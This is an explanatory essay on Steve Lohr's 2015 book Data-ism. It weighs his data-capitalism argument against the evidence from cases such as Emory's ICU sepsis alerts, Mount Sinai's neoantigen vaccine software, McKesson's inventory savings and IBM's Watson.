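# Steve Lohr's "Data-ism" (2015): its argument, case studies, cautions and reception

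## What is "data-ism", and what does Lohr claim about it?

*Data-ism* (2015) is a book by Steve Lohr, a technology reporter at The New York Times, about the growing use of data in decisions. Lohr argues that people in business, medicine and most other fields will rely more on data and analysis and less on experience and intuition, and he thinks they generally should.

Lohr was a foreign correspondent for the Times for a decade and briefly an editor before he began covering technology in the early 1990s, according to his British publisher, Oneworld. In 2013 he was on a Times team that won the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting for articles on the business practices of Apple and other technology companies. He had already written a history of computer programming, *Go To* (2001). HarperBusiness published *Data-ism* in the United States in March 2015, with the subtitle *The Revolution Transforming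 Decision Making, Consumer Behavior, and Almost Everything Else*. Oneworld's edition followed in May as *Data-ism: Inside the Big Data Revolution*. Both editions have the same eleven chapters, which run from "How Big Is Big Data?" through "The Rise of the Data Scientist" to "The Prying Eyes of Big Data" and "The Future: Data Capitalism".

### Basic terms

Big data means very large and varied digital records, together with the software that finds patterns in them. The records include web searches, GPS positions, genomes and readings from machine sensors. In *The Age of Big Data* (2012), an article for the Times, Lohr called the label "a meme and a marketing term" as well as shorthand for real advances in technology. He also thought that people made too much of volume. In *Sizing up big data*, an article from about 2013, he compared the data to the ocean, which holds a great deal of water that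 nobody can drink. Software has to make the data usable, and much of that software comes from artificial intelligence, particularly machine learning, in which a program improves at a task as it processes more examples.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows, here usually to predict, rank or recommend. The dating site Match.com uses algorithms to pair its members, and refines the algorithms by analysing how members react to one another. Data science is the work of collecting, cleaning and analysing data with statistics and software to make predictions or decisions.

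Data-driven decision making means choosing between options using measured evidence and analysis instead of habit or personal judgment. A shop manager who marks down coats every January because the shop has always done so is deciding by habit. Lohr's examples of data-driven retailers include Walmart and Kohl's, which analyse sales, prices, local demographics and the weather to decide what each store should stock and when to cut prices.

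One tool for this kind of decision making is the A/B test, an experiment that shows a change to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compares the results. For example, an online shop could test whether a new checkout page raises sales by showing it to a random half of its visitors and the old page to the rest. If the groups are large and one buys clearly more than the other, the page is probably the cause, because the visitors were split at random. A pattern in old sales records is weaker evidence, because two things can rise together without either causing the other.

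### From Brooks to Lohr to Harari

Interest in big data had spread well beyond technology companies by the start of 2012. Bilton (2012), in *At Davos, Discussions of a Global Data Deluge*, reported that the World Economic Forum was asking bankers, chancellors and educators how to manage the growing mass of data. Lohr's article *The Age of Big Data* appeared a few weeks later and contains an early version of his book's central claim. Lohr attributes the idea there to Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who predicted that decisions in business, economics and other fields would depend increasingly on data and analysis rather than experience and intuition.

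The Times columnist David Brooks named this outlook "data-ism" in February 2013. In his column "The Philosophy of Data", he called it "the rising philosophy of the day". According to Brooks, its followers assume that people should measure everything they can, that data offers a clear view free of emotion and ideology, and that it will help them foretell the future.

Brooks was sceptical, but he began with what data does well. It can show that an intuition is wrong. Candidates tend to believe that more advertising wins votes, but political scientists who studied the 2004 election found that 1,000 extra commercials in a county brought an advantage of only 0.19 percent. Data can also reveal patterns nobody had noticed. The psychologist James Pennebaker, for example, found that confident people use the word "I" less than others. Brooks left open whether data would improve decisions about the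 future, the question that matters most for Lohr.

Lohr took the word from his colleague Brooks because "it suggests the breadth of the phenomenon" (quoted in *Dataism*, a commentary from the public radio station HPPR). He gave it a more practical meaning, the view that people should increasingly base decisions on data and analysis rather than experience and intuition. Brooks's data-ism includes the belief that data is neutral and reliable, but a person can hold Lohr's view while distrusting many datasets.

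The historian Yuval Noah Harari later used the word, without the hyphen, for a much broader doctrine. In a passage from his book *Homo Deus*, quoted in Miessler's *Some thoughts on dataism*, he describes it as the belief that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's value depends on what it contributes to processing them. In *The Rise of Data Religion*, the abstract of a lecture at Cambridge, Harari (2016) described a faith that promises happiness and even eternal life through technology. Its believers hold that organisms are algorithms and that humanity's purpose is to build an all-embracing data-processing system and then merge into it.

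In Noema's interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari described dataism as a shift in authority. He said people once looked to gods, then to their own feelings, and now ask Google or Facebook what to study or whom to marry, but he added that he was not calling this good. HPPR's commentator found it hard to tell whether Harari meant it literally when he called dataism a "religion".

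Lohr's argument is less sweeping. A manager who consults an analysis before setting a price has accepted data-ism in Lohr's sense, without taking a position on what the universe consists of. Lohr also wants people to keep authority over decisions, with data as a guide, and calls it a pitfall to let software dictate them.

### The argument for data capitalism

Lohr set out his case in a short essay, *Data Capitalism*, on the website of the bookseller Porchlight Books. He begins with two ingredients, abundant data and the software from artificial intelligence that makes sense of it. To show how abundant data has become, he cites Brynjolfsson's estimate that only about 20 percent of what companies did in the 1990s left a digital trace, and that the share has since risen to 90 percent. The 90 percent includes both work that people create in digital form, such as e-mail, and activity that companies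 track digitally, for example with bar codes.

Lohr does not explain how Brynjolfsson arrived at either number, so they are best read as rough estimates. They also describe the data companies record, not the data they use. A firm can store every e-mail and bar-code scan and still base next year's budget on last year's. The numbers support the claim that data-driven decisions have become possible across most of a business, but they don't show how many managers make them.

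The microscope let scientists see cells, the telescope let astronomers see new galaxies, and in Lohr's view data and software now let companies observe their operations and customers in comparable new detail. He argues from history that a change in measurement leads to a change in management. In the late nineteenth century, railways, the telegraph, the telephone and accounting made it possible to run a company on a national scale. By the early twentieth century, Standard Oil, General Electric and DuPont were giants run by salaried managers, an arrangement that the historian Alfred D. Chandler Jr. named managerial capitalism.

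Lohr argues that later management fashions also went along with changes in computing. Conglomerates multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, the era of the centralised mainframe. The personal computer and the internet accompanied globalisation, the start-up economy and "re-engineering" (the redesign of a company's processes). Throughout, he says, finance remained managers' main yardstick, so he calls the present stage financial capitalism.

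Lohr argues that finance is a crude and mainly backward-looking guide to decisions. It counts money, which is only one of the things that go into a company's output. Financial reports describe the last three to six months, and they draw mostly on figures that a company produces for internal control. Big data adds information from outside the company, much of it about the present, and software can use it to estimate what will happen next. Lohr concludes that data will replace finance as the main guide to decisions, and he calls the coming stage data capitalism.

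The contrast is too sharp, because companies also forecast sales and draw up budgets, and a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. In Lohr's own example, the drug distributor McKesson used data to cut the inventory in its network by $1 billion. McKesson used the data to work out where it could save, but its reason for looking was still financial, and so is Lohr's measure of its success. If that case is typical, data capitalism would change how managers pursue profit, but profit would remain the goal.

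The three stages also differ somewhat in kind, because Chandler's term describes who runs a company and Lohr's two terms describe what those people consult. Salaried managers would still be in charge under data capitalism, and Lohr's argument depends on this because he expects them to determine how fast the change comes.

### Managers as the swing vote

Data and software change a company's decisions only if someone asks a question the data could answer and acts on the answer, even when it contradicts what experienced colleagues believe. Lohr calls managers, not data scientists, the "swing vote" on the speed of data-driven decision making, because in most companies a manager decides whether to use the model that data scientists build. He wants managers to be curious about data and to use it as the starting point of an inquiry, but he does not expect them to master statistics.

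Lohr supports the point with a 2011 forecast by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. It projected that the United States would need 140,000 to 190,000 more workers with "deep analytical" expertise, and another 1.5 million managers able to work with data, either newly hired or retrained. That is roughly eight to eleven managers for every specialist. Lohr's *Sizing up big data* gives 2020 as the date for this need, but McKinsey's report said 2018.

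Lohr saw signs that the supply was growing. Universities were founding institutes of data science, and David Yoffie of Harvard Business School estimated that a third or more of its 900 students had worked as programmers, which had once been rare there. This is thin evidence for such a broad claim, because Harvard's students are a small and unusual sample of future managers. McKinsey's number is a projection of how many people companies would need to exploit big data. It cannot show that managers who understand an analysis will follow it when it contradicts their judgment or threatens their position.

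### Will they, and should they?

Lohr predicts that decisions will rely more on data and also recommends that they should. His wording changed over the years. In 2012 he reported Brynjolfsson's view of how people *will* decide. *Sizing up big data* called big data a philosophy about how decisions "will be - and perhaps should be - made". *Data Capitalism* drops the "perhaps" and says that decisions of all kinds *should* rest increasingly on data and analysis. Lohr finds this basic drift hard to dispute, though he keeps a place for experience and intuition.

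Either claim could be true without the other. Managers have adopted methods that went on to disappoint them. In a column from the end of 2012, which NDTV reprinted as *Big data is great but don't forget intuition*, Lohr traced big data back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed workers with a stopwatch more than a century ago to redesign their jobs. Lohr remarked that enthusiasm for such methods had risen and fallen ever since. Even if data led to better decisions, managers might still ignore it, which is why the swing vote matters.

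To test the prediction, researchers would have to record how people make the same kinds of decisions, such as setting prices or hiring staff, over many years. The amount of stored data and the number of new data scientists are only indirect signs. Lohr says the change will not come overnight, and points out that bold 1990s forecasts about the internet came true about a decade late. The comparison is reasonable, but the prediction is hard to prove wrong without a deadline.

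Lohr expects good results from using data partly because it can correct "anchoring bias", the tendency to lean too heavily on a single or familiar piece of information. The best numbers he cites come from a 2011 study of 179 large companies by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. They found that companies adopting data-driven decision making had productivity gains 5 to 6 percent higher than other factors could explain. That difference is sizeable, but the companies chose their own methods, and a well-run company may be both more productive and quicker to adopt new tools. The figure alone therefore does not show how much of the gain came from data.

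Lohr also relies heavily on one economist, Brynjolfsson, who endorsed the book. The productivity study, the estimate of digital traces, the comparison with the microscope and the original prediction all come from him. They are therefore not independent support for Lohr's argument, though that does not make any of them wrong.

An experiment like an A/B test would be more convincing. A retailer could let software set prices in randomly chosen stores, let managers set them in the rest, and compare profits after a year. The comparison would have to include the cost of the software and analysts, and any harm to customers that profits do not reflect. Even a clear result would apply only to decisions like pricing, which stores make thousands of times and whose results they soon see. A chief executive may decide on a merger only once in a career, and a patient can die if a doctor relies on a wrong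 prediction.

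## What do the book's hospital cases show?

Lohr opens the book in the intensive-care unit of Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, where doctors were testing software that analyses patients' vital signs in real time and warns of danger. He also follows Jeffrey Hammerbacher, a data scientist who went from Facebook to cancer research at Mount Sinai in New York. When the book appeared in March 2015, neither project had yet shown a benefit to patients. Researchers connected with both have since published results.

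### How the Emory system works

In a typical intensive-care unit, the monitors beside each bed show about a dozen streams of data, including heart activity, breathing, brain waves and blood pressure. Nurses and doctors have to interpret them while caring for several patients. Claims Journal reported in 2013 that Tim Buchman, who directed critical care at Emory, admitted he could not say what had been going on with a patient over the last minute because so much data went by.

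Emory University described its system that year. Software from Excel Medical Electronics collects the monitors' readings and passes them to an IBM program, which analyses the data as they arrive instead of storing them for later. Emory's own algorithms look for patterns that could indicate a serious complication, such as heart failure, pneumonia or sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs). The system then alerts the staff.

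One use is to spot atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often causes no symptoms but can lead to a stroke. The software plots the patient's data as red and green dots, and certain patterns of dots are an early sign of the condition. If the sign is correct, a doctor who sees it may be able to treat the patient before the irregular rhythm becomes sustained.

In *The Smarter ICU*, a spring 2015 interview in Emory Medicine, Buchman compared such software to a car's satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the driver in charge. He also thought it could make up for the selective memory of doctors, who remember their latest patient better than a similar one from four years ago. Both points fit Lohr's view that data should guide people's decisions and correct their biases.

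### Checking the book's figures

A typical 20-bed intensive-care unit generates an estimated 160,000 data points a second, or 8,000 per bed, according to a passage from the book in Goodreads' *Data-ism Quotes*. Emory University's own publications from 2015 give lower figures. Its graphic *Harnessing Big Data for Better Results* gives 1,000 to 2,000 per patient, and *Saving Lives with Big Data*, by Christian Larsen, who was dean of Emory's medical school, gives more than 2,000.

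The lower figures cover what the software collects and analyses, while Lohr's covers everything the unit generates. Buchman said that each patient generates "several thousand" points a second, so 8,000 is plausible. If it is right, Emory's software was using roughly an eighth to a quarter of the data. The university's 2013 announcement gives more than 100,000 points per patient per second, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless it was meant for a whole unit. In a unit of 20 beds, that would be about 5,000 per patient.

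Lohr also cites research at Emory which found that doctors and nurses make about 100 decisions a day per patient, or more than 9.3 million a year "in an ICU". The two numbers cannot both describe a 20-bed unit, where 100 decisions a day per patient would come to at most 730,000 a year. Reaching 9.3 million would take about 255 patients at a time, so the larger number probably covers Emory's whole hospital system. According to the Emory Critical Care Center, the system now has 354 adult intensive-care beds in six hospitals, and 255 patients would fill 72 percent of them. The number of beds may have been different when the researchers made their count.

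Lohr concludes that there is "ample room for error", but most of these decisions are probably minor. Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues followed five doctors in a German surgical intensive-care unit for *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (2026). The doctors averaged 472 decisions each per 12-hour shift. The researchers rated about 90 percent of the 17,953 decisions as small, such as stopping a stable medication, and only eight as large. They devised the rating scale themselves and had not validated it, but the imbalance is so great that a better scale would probably show it too.

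### What Emory had shown by 2015

The Emory project began in 2010 and had involved about $250,000 by late 2013. Buchman said then that he was at least two years from starting a study comparing patients under the new monitoring with patients under conventional care. William Hersh, who headed medical informatics at Oregon Health & Science University, told Claims Journal that predictive medicine would arrive when doctors could show that they were preventing problems as well as predicting them. Emory had not shown this when Lohr's book came out, but Larsen was already writing that doctors could use the data to identify which medication would make a discharged patient 20 percent less likely to return.

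More alerts can also do harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had warned of "alarm fatigue", in which alarms sound so often that staff stop noticing them. It counted at least 80 deaths in which this was a factor over three and a half years. A system that warns of sepsis therefore has to be right often enough for nurses to keep paying attention.

The Emory Critical Care Center does credit a related programme with shorter stays and lower costs. The programme began in 2014 with a $10.7 million grant, and its specialists monitor intensive-care patients remotely. But it also trained more staff and gave hospitals access to remote doctors, so its results do not show how much data analysis contributed.

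### Predicting sepsis

Emory's best-known published result is an algorithm for predicting sepsis. Doctors want to detect sepsis early because each hour's delay in giving antibiotics raises the risk of death. Shamim Nemati and his colleagues reported the algorithm in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Accurate Prediction of Sepsis* (2018). They developed it on more than 31,000 intensive care admissions at two Emory hospitals and tested it on the records of more than 52,000 patients in a public database. They excluded patients who had sepsis on arrival or developed it within four hours.

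Every hour, the algorithm uses 65 measures of a patient's condition to estimate the risk of sepsis over the next 4, 6, 8 or 12 hours, and lists the factors that contributed most to the estimate. Eastman (2018) explains in *Life-saving predictions from the ICU* that some of the measures depend on continuous monitoring, because a disorderly heart rate and blood pressure can be an early sign of sepsis. The algorithm still reduces thousands of readings a second to 65 numbers an hour. The main task is choosing the right measures, which supports Lohr's remark that people make too much of the volume of data.

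The algorithm scored 0.83 to 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Given one patient who was about to develop sepsis and one who was not, it would assign the first a higher risk about 84 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. A model that ranks patients well can still produce many false alarms. *Bug Wars*, a 2025 review of artificial intelligence in sepsis care, gives the algorithm's specificity as 0.63 to 0.67, so it would wrongly flag 33 to 37 of every 100 cases without sepsis. Buchman proposed having a remote team check the alerts so that bedside nurses would not have to deal with all of them.

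Nemati's team used past records, so no patient's treatment changed. The researchers wrote that they still needed a prospective study to find out whether the predictions were useful. A successor, *DeepAISE* (2019), describes a patient whom the model identified nearly 24 hours before treatment began. This example illustrates what an early warning could look like, but it doesn't show whether the warning would have changed the outcome.

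Nemati later worked at the University of California San Diego, where his group built another model, COMPOSER, using patient records from San Diego and Emory. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when two emergency departments in San Diego began using it. The model sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. To limit false alarms, it labels a case "indeterminate" if the patient is too unlike those in its training data.

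The researchers estimated that the alerts cut in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The actual death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3 percent before the alerts to 9.5 percent afterwards. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical model's forecast that the rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4 percent. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study covered less than five months of alerts. The study is the closest link between Emory's data and a measured benefit, but it concerns emergency departments and a model that runs on electronic health records, not the bedside streams that Lohr saw.

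### Do such alerts help patients?

Few researchers have measured this directly. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from August 2025, covers 11 studies. Only three examined what happened to patients after hospitals began using the alerts, while the other eight dealt with building models and testing their accuracy.

The best recent evidence comes from randomised trials in emergency care, in which alerts led to faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes two of them. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with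 22.5 for the other patients. In the second trial, at a hospital in Thailand, 68.4 percent of the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1 percent of the control group.

Evidence that alerts save lives is weaker. The largest study followed a system called TREWS, which monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Boussina and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which a sepsis algorithm reduced deaths in intensive care, but the trial had only 142 patients.

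Some widely used systems have performed badly. When outside researchers tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, it caught only 33 percent of cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a review from February 2026, concludes that automated screening, with or without AI, has not consistently improved care or outcomes. Hieber and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no evidence yet supports the routine use of AI-based decision support in intensive care.

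The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend that hospitals screen high-risk patients for sepsis. The tools they list are simple scores such as NEWS, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Using such a score is data-driven decision making in Lohr's sense, but a nurse can calculate it by hand, without big data.

### Hammerbacher and Mount Sinai

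Lohr told Hammerbacher's story in *On the Case at Mount Sinai, It’s Dr. Data* (2015), an excerpt from the book that the Times ran just before publication. Hammerbacher studied mathematics at Harvard and joined the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2005, where he built models of mortgage securities. He left within a year because he thought making the models ever more complex was a bad use of his skills. At Facebook he started the data team and ran A/B tests of page layouts and features. He then co-founded Cloudera, which makes software for data science. By 2013 he was spending most of his time in New York, building a research team at Mount Sinai's medical school, though he had no academic training in medicine or biology.

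Eric Schadt, the computational biologist who recruited him, wanted to turn medicine into an information science. Schadt argued that chronic diseases arise from many genes, not single ones, along with factors such as weight, age, smoking and exposure to toxins, all of which researchers can record and model. He hoped to make medicine more like physics and climatology, which he considered far more mature in their use of numbers.

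Hammerbacher's ten-person team worked on the "computational pipeline", the series of programs that turns a patient's genetic data into a choice of treatment, while other researchers at Mount Sinai did the basic science of personalised cancer treatment. His team aimed to automate the pipeline work to make the treatment affordable.

Hammerbacher said that the work could change how doctors treat patients "in two or three years". This was optimistic, because researchers would first have to show that a treatment worked, and hospitals take time to adopt new treatments. Schadt's comparison with climatology also suggests slower progress, since climate scientists are still refining their models after decades of work. Elsewhere in the article Hammerbacher is more modest. His remark about data scientists, "We're not the most important people, but we can help," has held up better than his prediction.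 He had also come to think that the body might be harder to capture in mathematics than finance or social networks.

### From the pipeline to a vaccine

The group's main product was software for designing cancer vaccines. Mutations in a tumour can produce altered proteins, and the immune system may recognise pieces of them, called neoantigens, as foreign. A personalised vaccine contains some of the patient's neoantigens and is meant to provoke an immune attack on any cancer that remains after treatment. Patients rarely share mutations, so researchers have to choose neoantigens for each patient.

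*Computational Pipeline for the PGV-001 Neoantigen Vaccine Trial* (Rubinsteyn, Kodysh and colleagues, 2018), which Hammerbacher co-wrote, explains how the software does this. It compares DNA from the tumour with DNA from healthy cells to find the mutations. It uses the tumour's RNA, which shows which genes are active, to work out the altered proteins and estimate how common each one is. It then predicts how strongly pieces of these proteins will bind to the molecules that display them to immune cells, and ranks the pieces by multiplying a binding score by an abundance score. A manufacturer tries to make the top 15 and delivers ten for the vaccine.

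The researchers had "no rigorous justification" for multiplying the two scores, only the intuition that a good target needs both properties. The software cut the analysis from as much as four days per patient to one when it ran on five or more computers. The group made it free for others to use. But by January 2018, nearly three years after Hammerbacher's forecast, the trial had treated one patient.

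Saxena, Marron and colleagues, including Hammerbacher and Schadt, reported the full results in *PGV001, a Multi-Peptide Personalized Neoantigen Vaccine Platform* (2025). Of 14 patients who enrolled, 13 received the vaccine and 11 completed the course. The vaccine appeared safe, and every vaccinated patient developed an immune response to it. These responses are evidence that the software can pick targets the immune system recognises.

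The trial does not show that the vaccine keeps people alive. After five years, six of the 13 patients were alive and three of those were free of tumours, according to Mount Sinai's *Personalized Cancer Vaccine Proves Promising in a Phase 1 Trial* (2025). The patients had five different types of cancer and the trial had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have survived without the vaccine. Nina Bhardwaj, who led the trial, also considers it too small to draw conclusions about survival from. Her team is now testing the vaccine in prostate cancer and glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

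In a second early trial, the team gave the vaccine with an existing immunotherapy drug to ten patients with bladder cancer. Mount Sinai reported in 2026 that preparing a vaccine took a median of 20 weeks. The software needs at most four days of that, so faster software could shorten the wait only slightly.

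## What do the book's business cases show?

Lohr's business cases include a drug distributor, a technology company, retailers and a vineyard. The largest figure is a $1 billion cut in inventory at McKesson, the distributor. In his essay for Porchlight Books, Lohr attributes the cut to software that analysed product, location and transport data from scanners and sensors.

### How McKesson freed $1 billion

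McKesson delivers about a third of the prescription drugs in the United States. In 2013 it bought 43,000 products from 2,500 suppliers and sent them through 30 distribution centres to 26,000 customer locations, according to the presentation *A Holistic Supply Chain Management Solution* (Walker, Gooby and Katircioglu, 2013). Donald Walker, the McKesson executive whom Lohr quotes, gave it with a colleague and a scientist from IBM Research, which had built the software. They were competing for a prize in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan operations.

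A distributor needs enough stock to last until the next delivery, plus a reserve in case demand jumps or a delivery is late. More frequent deliveries let each warehouse hold less stock, and more predictable ones let it keep a smaller reserve. McKesson delivered to its local centres more often and took over shipping from some suppliers to make arrival times more regular.

Keeping a slow-selling drug in one place also reduces the spare stock needed, because high demand in one region often coincides with low demand in another. For example, 25 warehouses that each keep 20 spare packs of a rare drug hold 500 in all. If demand varies equally and independently at each, a single central warehouse needs only 100 spare packs for the same protection against shortages, because the variation in total demand grows with the square root of the number of warehouses.

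About 2,200 products, or 5 percent of McKesson's range, made up 80 percent of its volume, and the rest sold slowly by comparison. Under the IBM model's recommendations, 35 percent of items would take a different route. McKesson began storing some drugs centrally and sending them out by air, which halved its stock of those drugs and improved service to customers.

The software drew on hundreds of millions of records, but some of its mathematics was old. For example, it set order sizes with a 1913 formula that balances the cost of placing an order against the cost of storing the goods. The team also had to win managers' trust by showing that the model could reproduce the company's profit-and-loss figures in detail, which fits Lohr's description of managers as the swing vote.

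Walker and colleagues put the total saving at $1,091 million, all on branded drugs. Inventory accounted for $723 million and goods in transit for $368 million. Lohr's phrase about inventory "flowing through its network" can cover both. The abstract of *Supply Chain Scenario Modeler*, a paper on the project, calls the total "committed capital", meaning money tied up in the business.

McKesson's total inventory nevertheless grew 21 percent, from $8.5 billion in March 2009, the year the project began (McKesson, 2009), to $10.3 billion in March 2013 (McKesson, 2013), while annual revenue rose by about 15 percent. The savings could still be real, because they cover only branded drugs, and McKesson acquired more stock by buying other companies in those years. But the balance sheet does not confirm them, and the $1 billion, roughly an eighth of the company's starting inventory, is best read as the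 project team's own estimate.

The $1 billion McKesson freed by reducing inventory was cash it could use once, for example to repay debt, rather than profit. If it would otherwise have borrowed that money at 5 percent, the reduction would save about $50 million a year in interest, plus any savings on storage and waste.

### IBM's bet on Watson

Lohr's third chapter, "Bet the Company", is about IBM, which was betting that businesses would pay heavily for software and advice to help them analyse data. Lohr presents IBM as a giant recovering from near collapse. Analytics (2014), a trade magazine, gave a similar account and credited IBM's use of data in its own decisions with helping it survive.

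The best-known part of IBM's bet was Watson, a computer that beat the champion Ken Jennings at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Lohr describes IBM offering Watson over the internet and encouraging outside developers to write software for it. In 2015 IBM made Watson Health a separate business. IBM spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and scans from hundreds of millions of patients.

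Six years later, Lohr (2021) interviewed more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists for a Times article, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* He found that Watson had not transformed any industry or revived IBM. The company's share price was more than 10 percent lower than at the time of the quiz, while those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had multiplied.

The most expensive disappointment was in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a system, based on IBM's Watson, that would read patients' records and the scientific literature, then recommend treatments. Watson had trouble interpreting doctors' notes, and when the hospital changed its electronic records system, Watson could not access the patient data. MD Anderson abandoned the project in 2016 after spending four years and $62 million on it.

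At the University of North Carolina, IBM's staff struggled with messy and incomplete genetic data. They and the university's cancer doctors eventually found that Watson was suited to searching thousands of research papers for the mutations in a patient's tumour, and it sometimes pointed to treatments the doctors might have missed. IBM turned this into a product, Watson for Genomics, but withdrew it at the end of 2020 because it was not useful or flexible enough to sell well.

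MD Anderson had both of Lohr's ingredients, years of patient records and IBM's most famous software, but the software could not reliably use the records in their existing form. McKesson's data were much easier to work with because a scan of a box identifies the product and its location, while a doctor's note may be abbreviated, ambiguous or incomplete.

IBM's executives also did not take good advice from the company's own scientists. David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson, warned colleagues that it was designed for a quiz and might fail a reading test for second-graders. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he told Lohr. Former IBM employees pointed out that most of its top managers came from sales and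 services, and the company's marketing claimed more for Watson than its scientists knew it could do.

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, denied that the company had overpromised on Watson (Hackett and Lashinsky, 2019, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Says Company 'Never Overpromised' on Watson A.I*). Her denial is hard to reconcile with her description of health care as IBM's "moon shot", or with an IBM report that called Watson "the future of knowing".

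By 2021 Watson had become a set of tools for routine work such as answering customers' questions. IBM said Watson had 40,000 customers, more than twice as many as four years earlier, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence found that it did as well as its large rivals on standard language tasks. Lohr thought Watson might finally become a solid business, though IBM did not publish its financial results.

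IBM was then considering a sale of Watson Health. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the unit's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm, which renamed the business Merative. The price was more than $1 billion, according to press reports. If that figure is roughly right, IBM recovered only a fraction of what it had spent on acquisitions.

### Watering vines at Gallo

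IBM had more success with narrower projects. One was at the California winemaker E. & J. Gallo, whose vineyards are another of Lohr's cases. Gallo's staff already analysed satellite images of nearly 20,000 acres of vines, but its irrigation system could adjust the water only for plots of up to 10 acres, as Fortune (2016) explained. The IBM researcher Hendrik Hamann recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *The Nexus Linking IBM, California Wine, and Climate Modeling* that Gallo had yield maps detailed to a couple of metres but could do little with them.

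IBM and Gallo fitted a 10-acre site with sensors for soil, sun and weather, and combined the readings with forecasts, satellite images and harvest records. They also tested irrigation that varied across a 31-acre Cabernet Sauvignon vineyard. The vines became more uniform and used water more efficiently, with no loss of quality, according to Wines & Vines' *Gallo wins Innovation Award* (2015).

Gallo had to change its irrigation equipment before it could act on its data. A map showing that one row of vines needs less water is of little use if the same valve serves the whole plot. The trial covered less than 0.2 percent of the area that Gallo monitored by satellite, so it is unclear whether the benefits would justify the cost of new equipment elsewhere. Experiments in vineyards are also slow, because there is only one harvest a year.

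### Correlation and context in retail

Shops can test ideas much faster with data. Lohr's sixth chapter is called "Data Storytelling: Correlation and Context", and retail offers simple examples of both. Correlation means that two things tend to rise and fall together, and context is the other knowledge that helps explain why.

Walmart found that its stores ran out of strawberry Pop-Tarts when forecasters predicted a hurricane. The likely reason, according to Slate's IBM-sponsored feature *What the Weather Has in Stores* (2015), is that Pop-Tarts keep for a long time without refrigeration, which makes them useful in a power cut.

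Walmart could have sent more Pop-Tarts to Florida without knowing why people bought them, because the correlation was enough to predict demand. But if customers buy them to prepare for power cuts, they will probably also want other food that keeps without a refrigerator, and they may buy the same things before an ice storm. A manager would have no reason to expect either from the correlation alone.

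Some correlations have no such explanation. In 2011 IBM publicised a link between the height of shoe heels and the state of the economy. Prickett Morgan (2011) responded in *Feeling Like A Heel* by reminding readers that correlation is not causation. Anyone who searches enough data will find many patterns that arose by chance and will not last. In his essay, Lohr therefore tells readers to ask whether a pattern is significant and whether they are measuring what they really want to know.

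The difference matters most when a shop wants to change what customers do. Michael Haydock, an IBM data scientist whom Lohr profiles, had worked on a problem of this kind at Fingerhut, a mail-order company. Fingerhut sent each of its 7 million customers up to 120 catalogues a year and decided on each mailing separately, so many customers received catalogues that led to no extra purchases. *Optimizing Customer Mail Streams at Fingerhut* (Campbell, Erdahl and colleagues, 2001), which Haydock co-wrote, describes software that chose the most profitable sequence of catalogues for each customer. Fingerhut ran the software every week and reported higher profits.

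To choose well, a company has to know how much a catalogue adds to sales, and past records can give a badly wrong answer. In an invented example, a shop with 10,000 customers mails a catalogue to 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 spend an average of $60 the next month, while the others spend $40. The manager concludes that each catalogue adds $20 in sales and, since it costs only $3 to print and post, plans to send it to everybody.

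But the shop chose its most loyal customers for the mailing, and they would have spent more anyway. So the manager runs an A/B test, sending the next catalogue to a random 5,000 customers and nothing to the other 5,000. This time the first group spends an average of $43 and the second $42. The catalogue adds about $1 in sales per customer, which does not cover its cost.

| Invented figures | Customers with catalogue | Customers without | Difference |
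|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| A/B test | $43 | $42 | $1 |

If customers' spending typically differs from the average by $30, the $1 estimate has a margin of error of about $1.20 in either direction. The catalogue may therefore have no effect, or it may add as much as $2.20, which is still less than the $3 it costs. The manager would be right to cancel the larger mailing. A catalogue could still pay for itself among some groups of customers, and the manager could run another test to look for them.

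### From success stories to larger samples

A success story can show that something is possible and how it happened. McKesson's case, for example, shows how better information can reduce stock, and another distributor could try the same steps. But a handful of such cases is not enough to estimate how often these projects succeed, because companies that fail have less reason to talk to a reporter or compete for a prize. A story may also be told before the outcome is known. In early 2015 Watson still looked promising, and MD Anderson had not yet given up on it.

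Several of the cases also come from the customers and staff of one company, IBM, which had a strong interest in showing that data analysis pays. IBM built McKesson's model, worked with Gallo, employed Haydock and supplied software for the intensive-care project at Emory.

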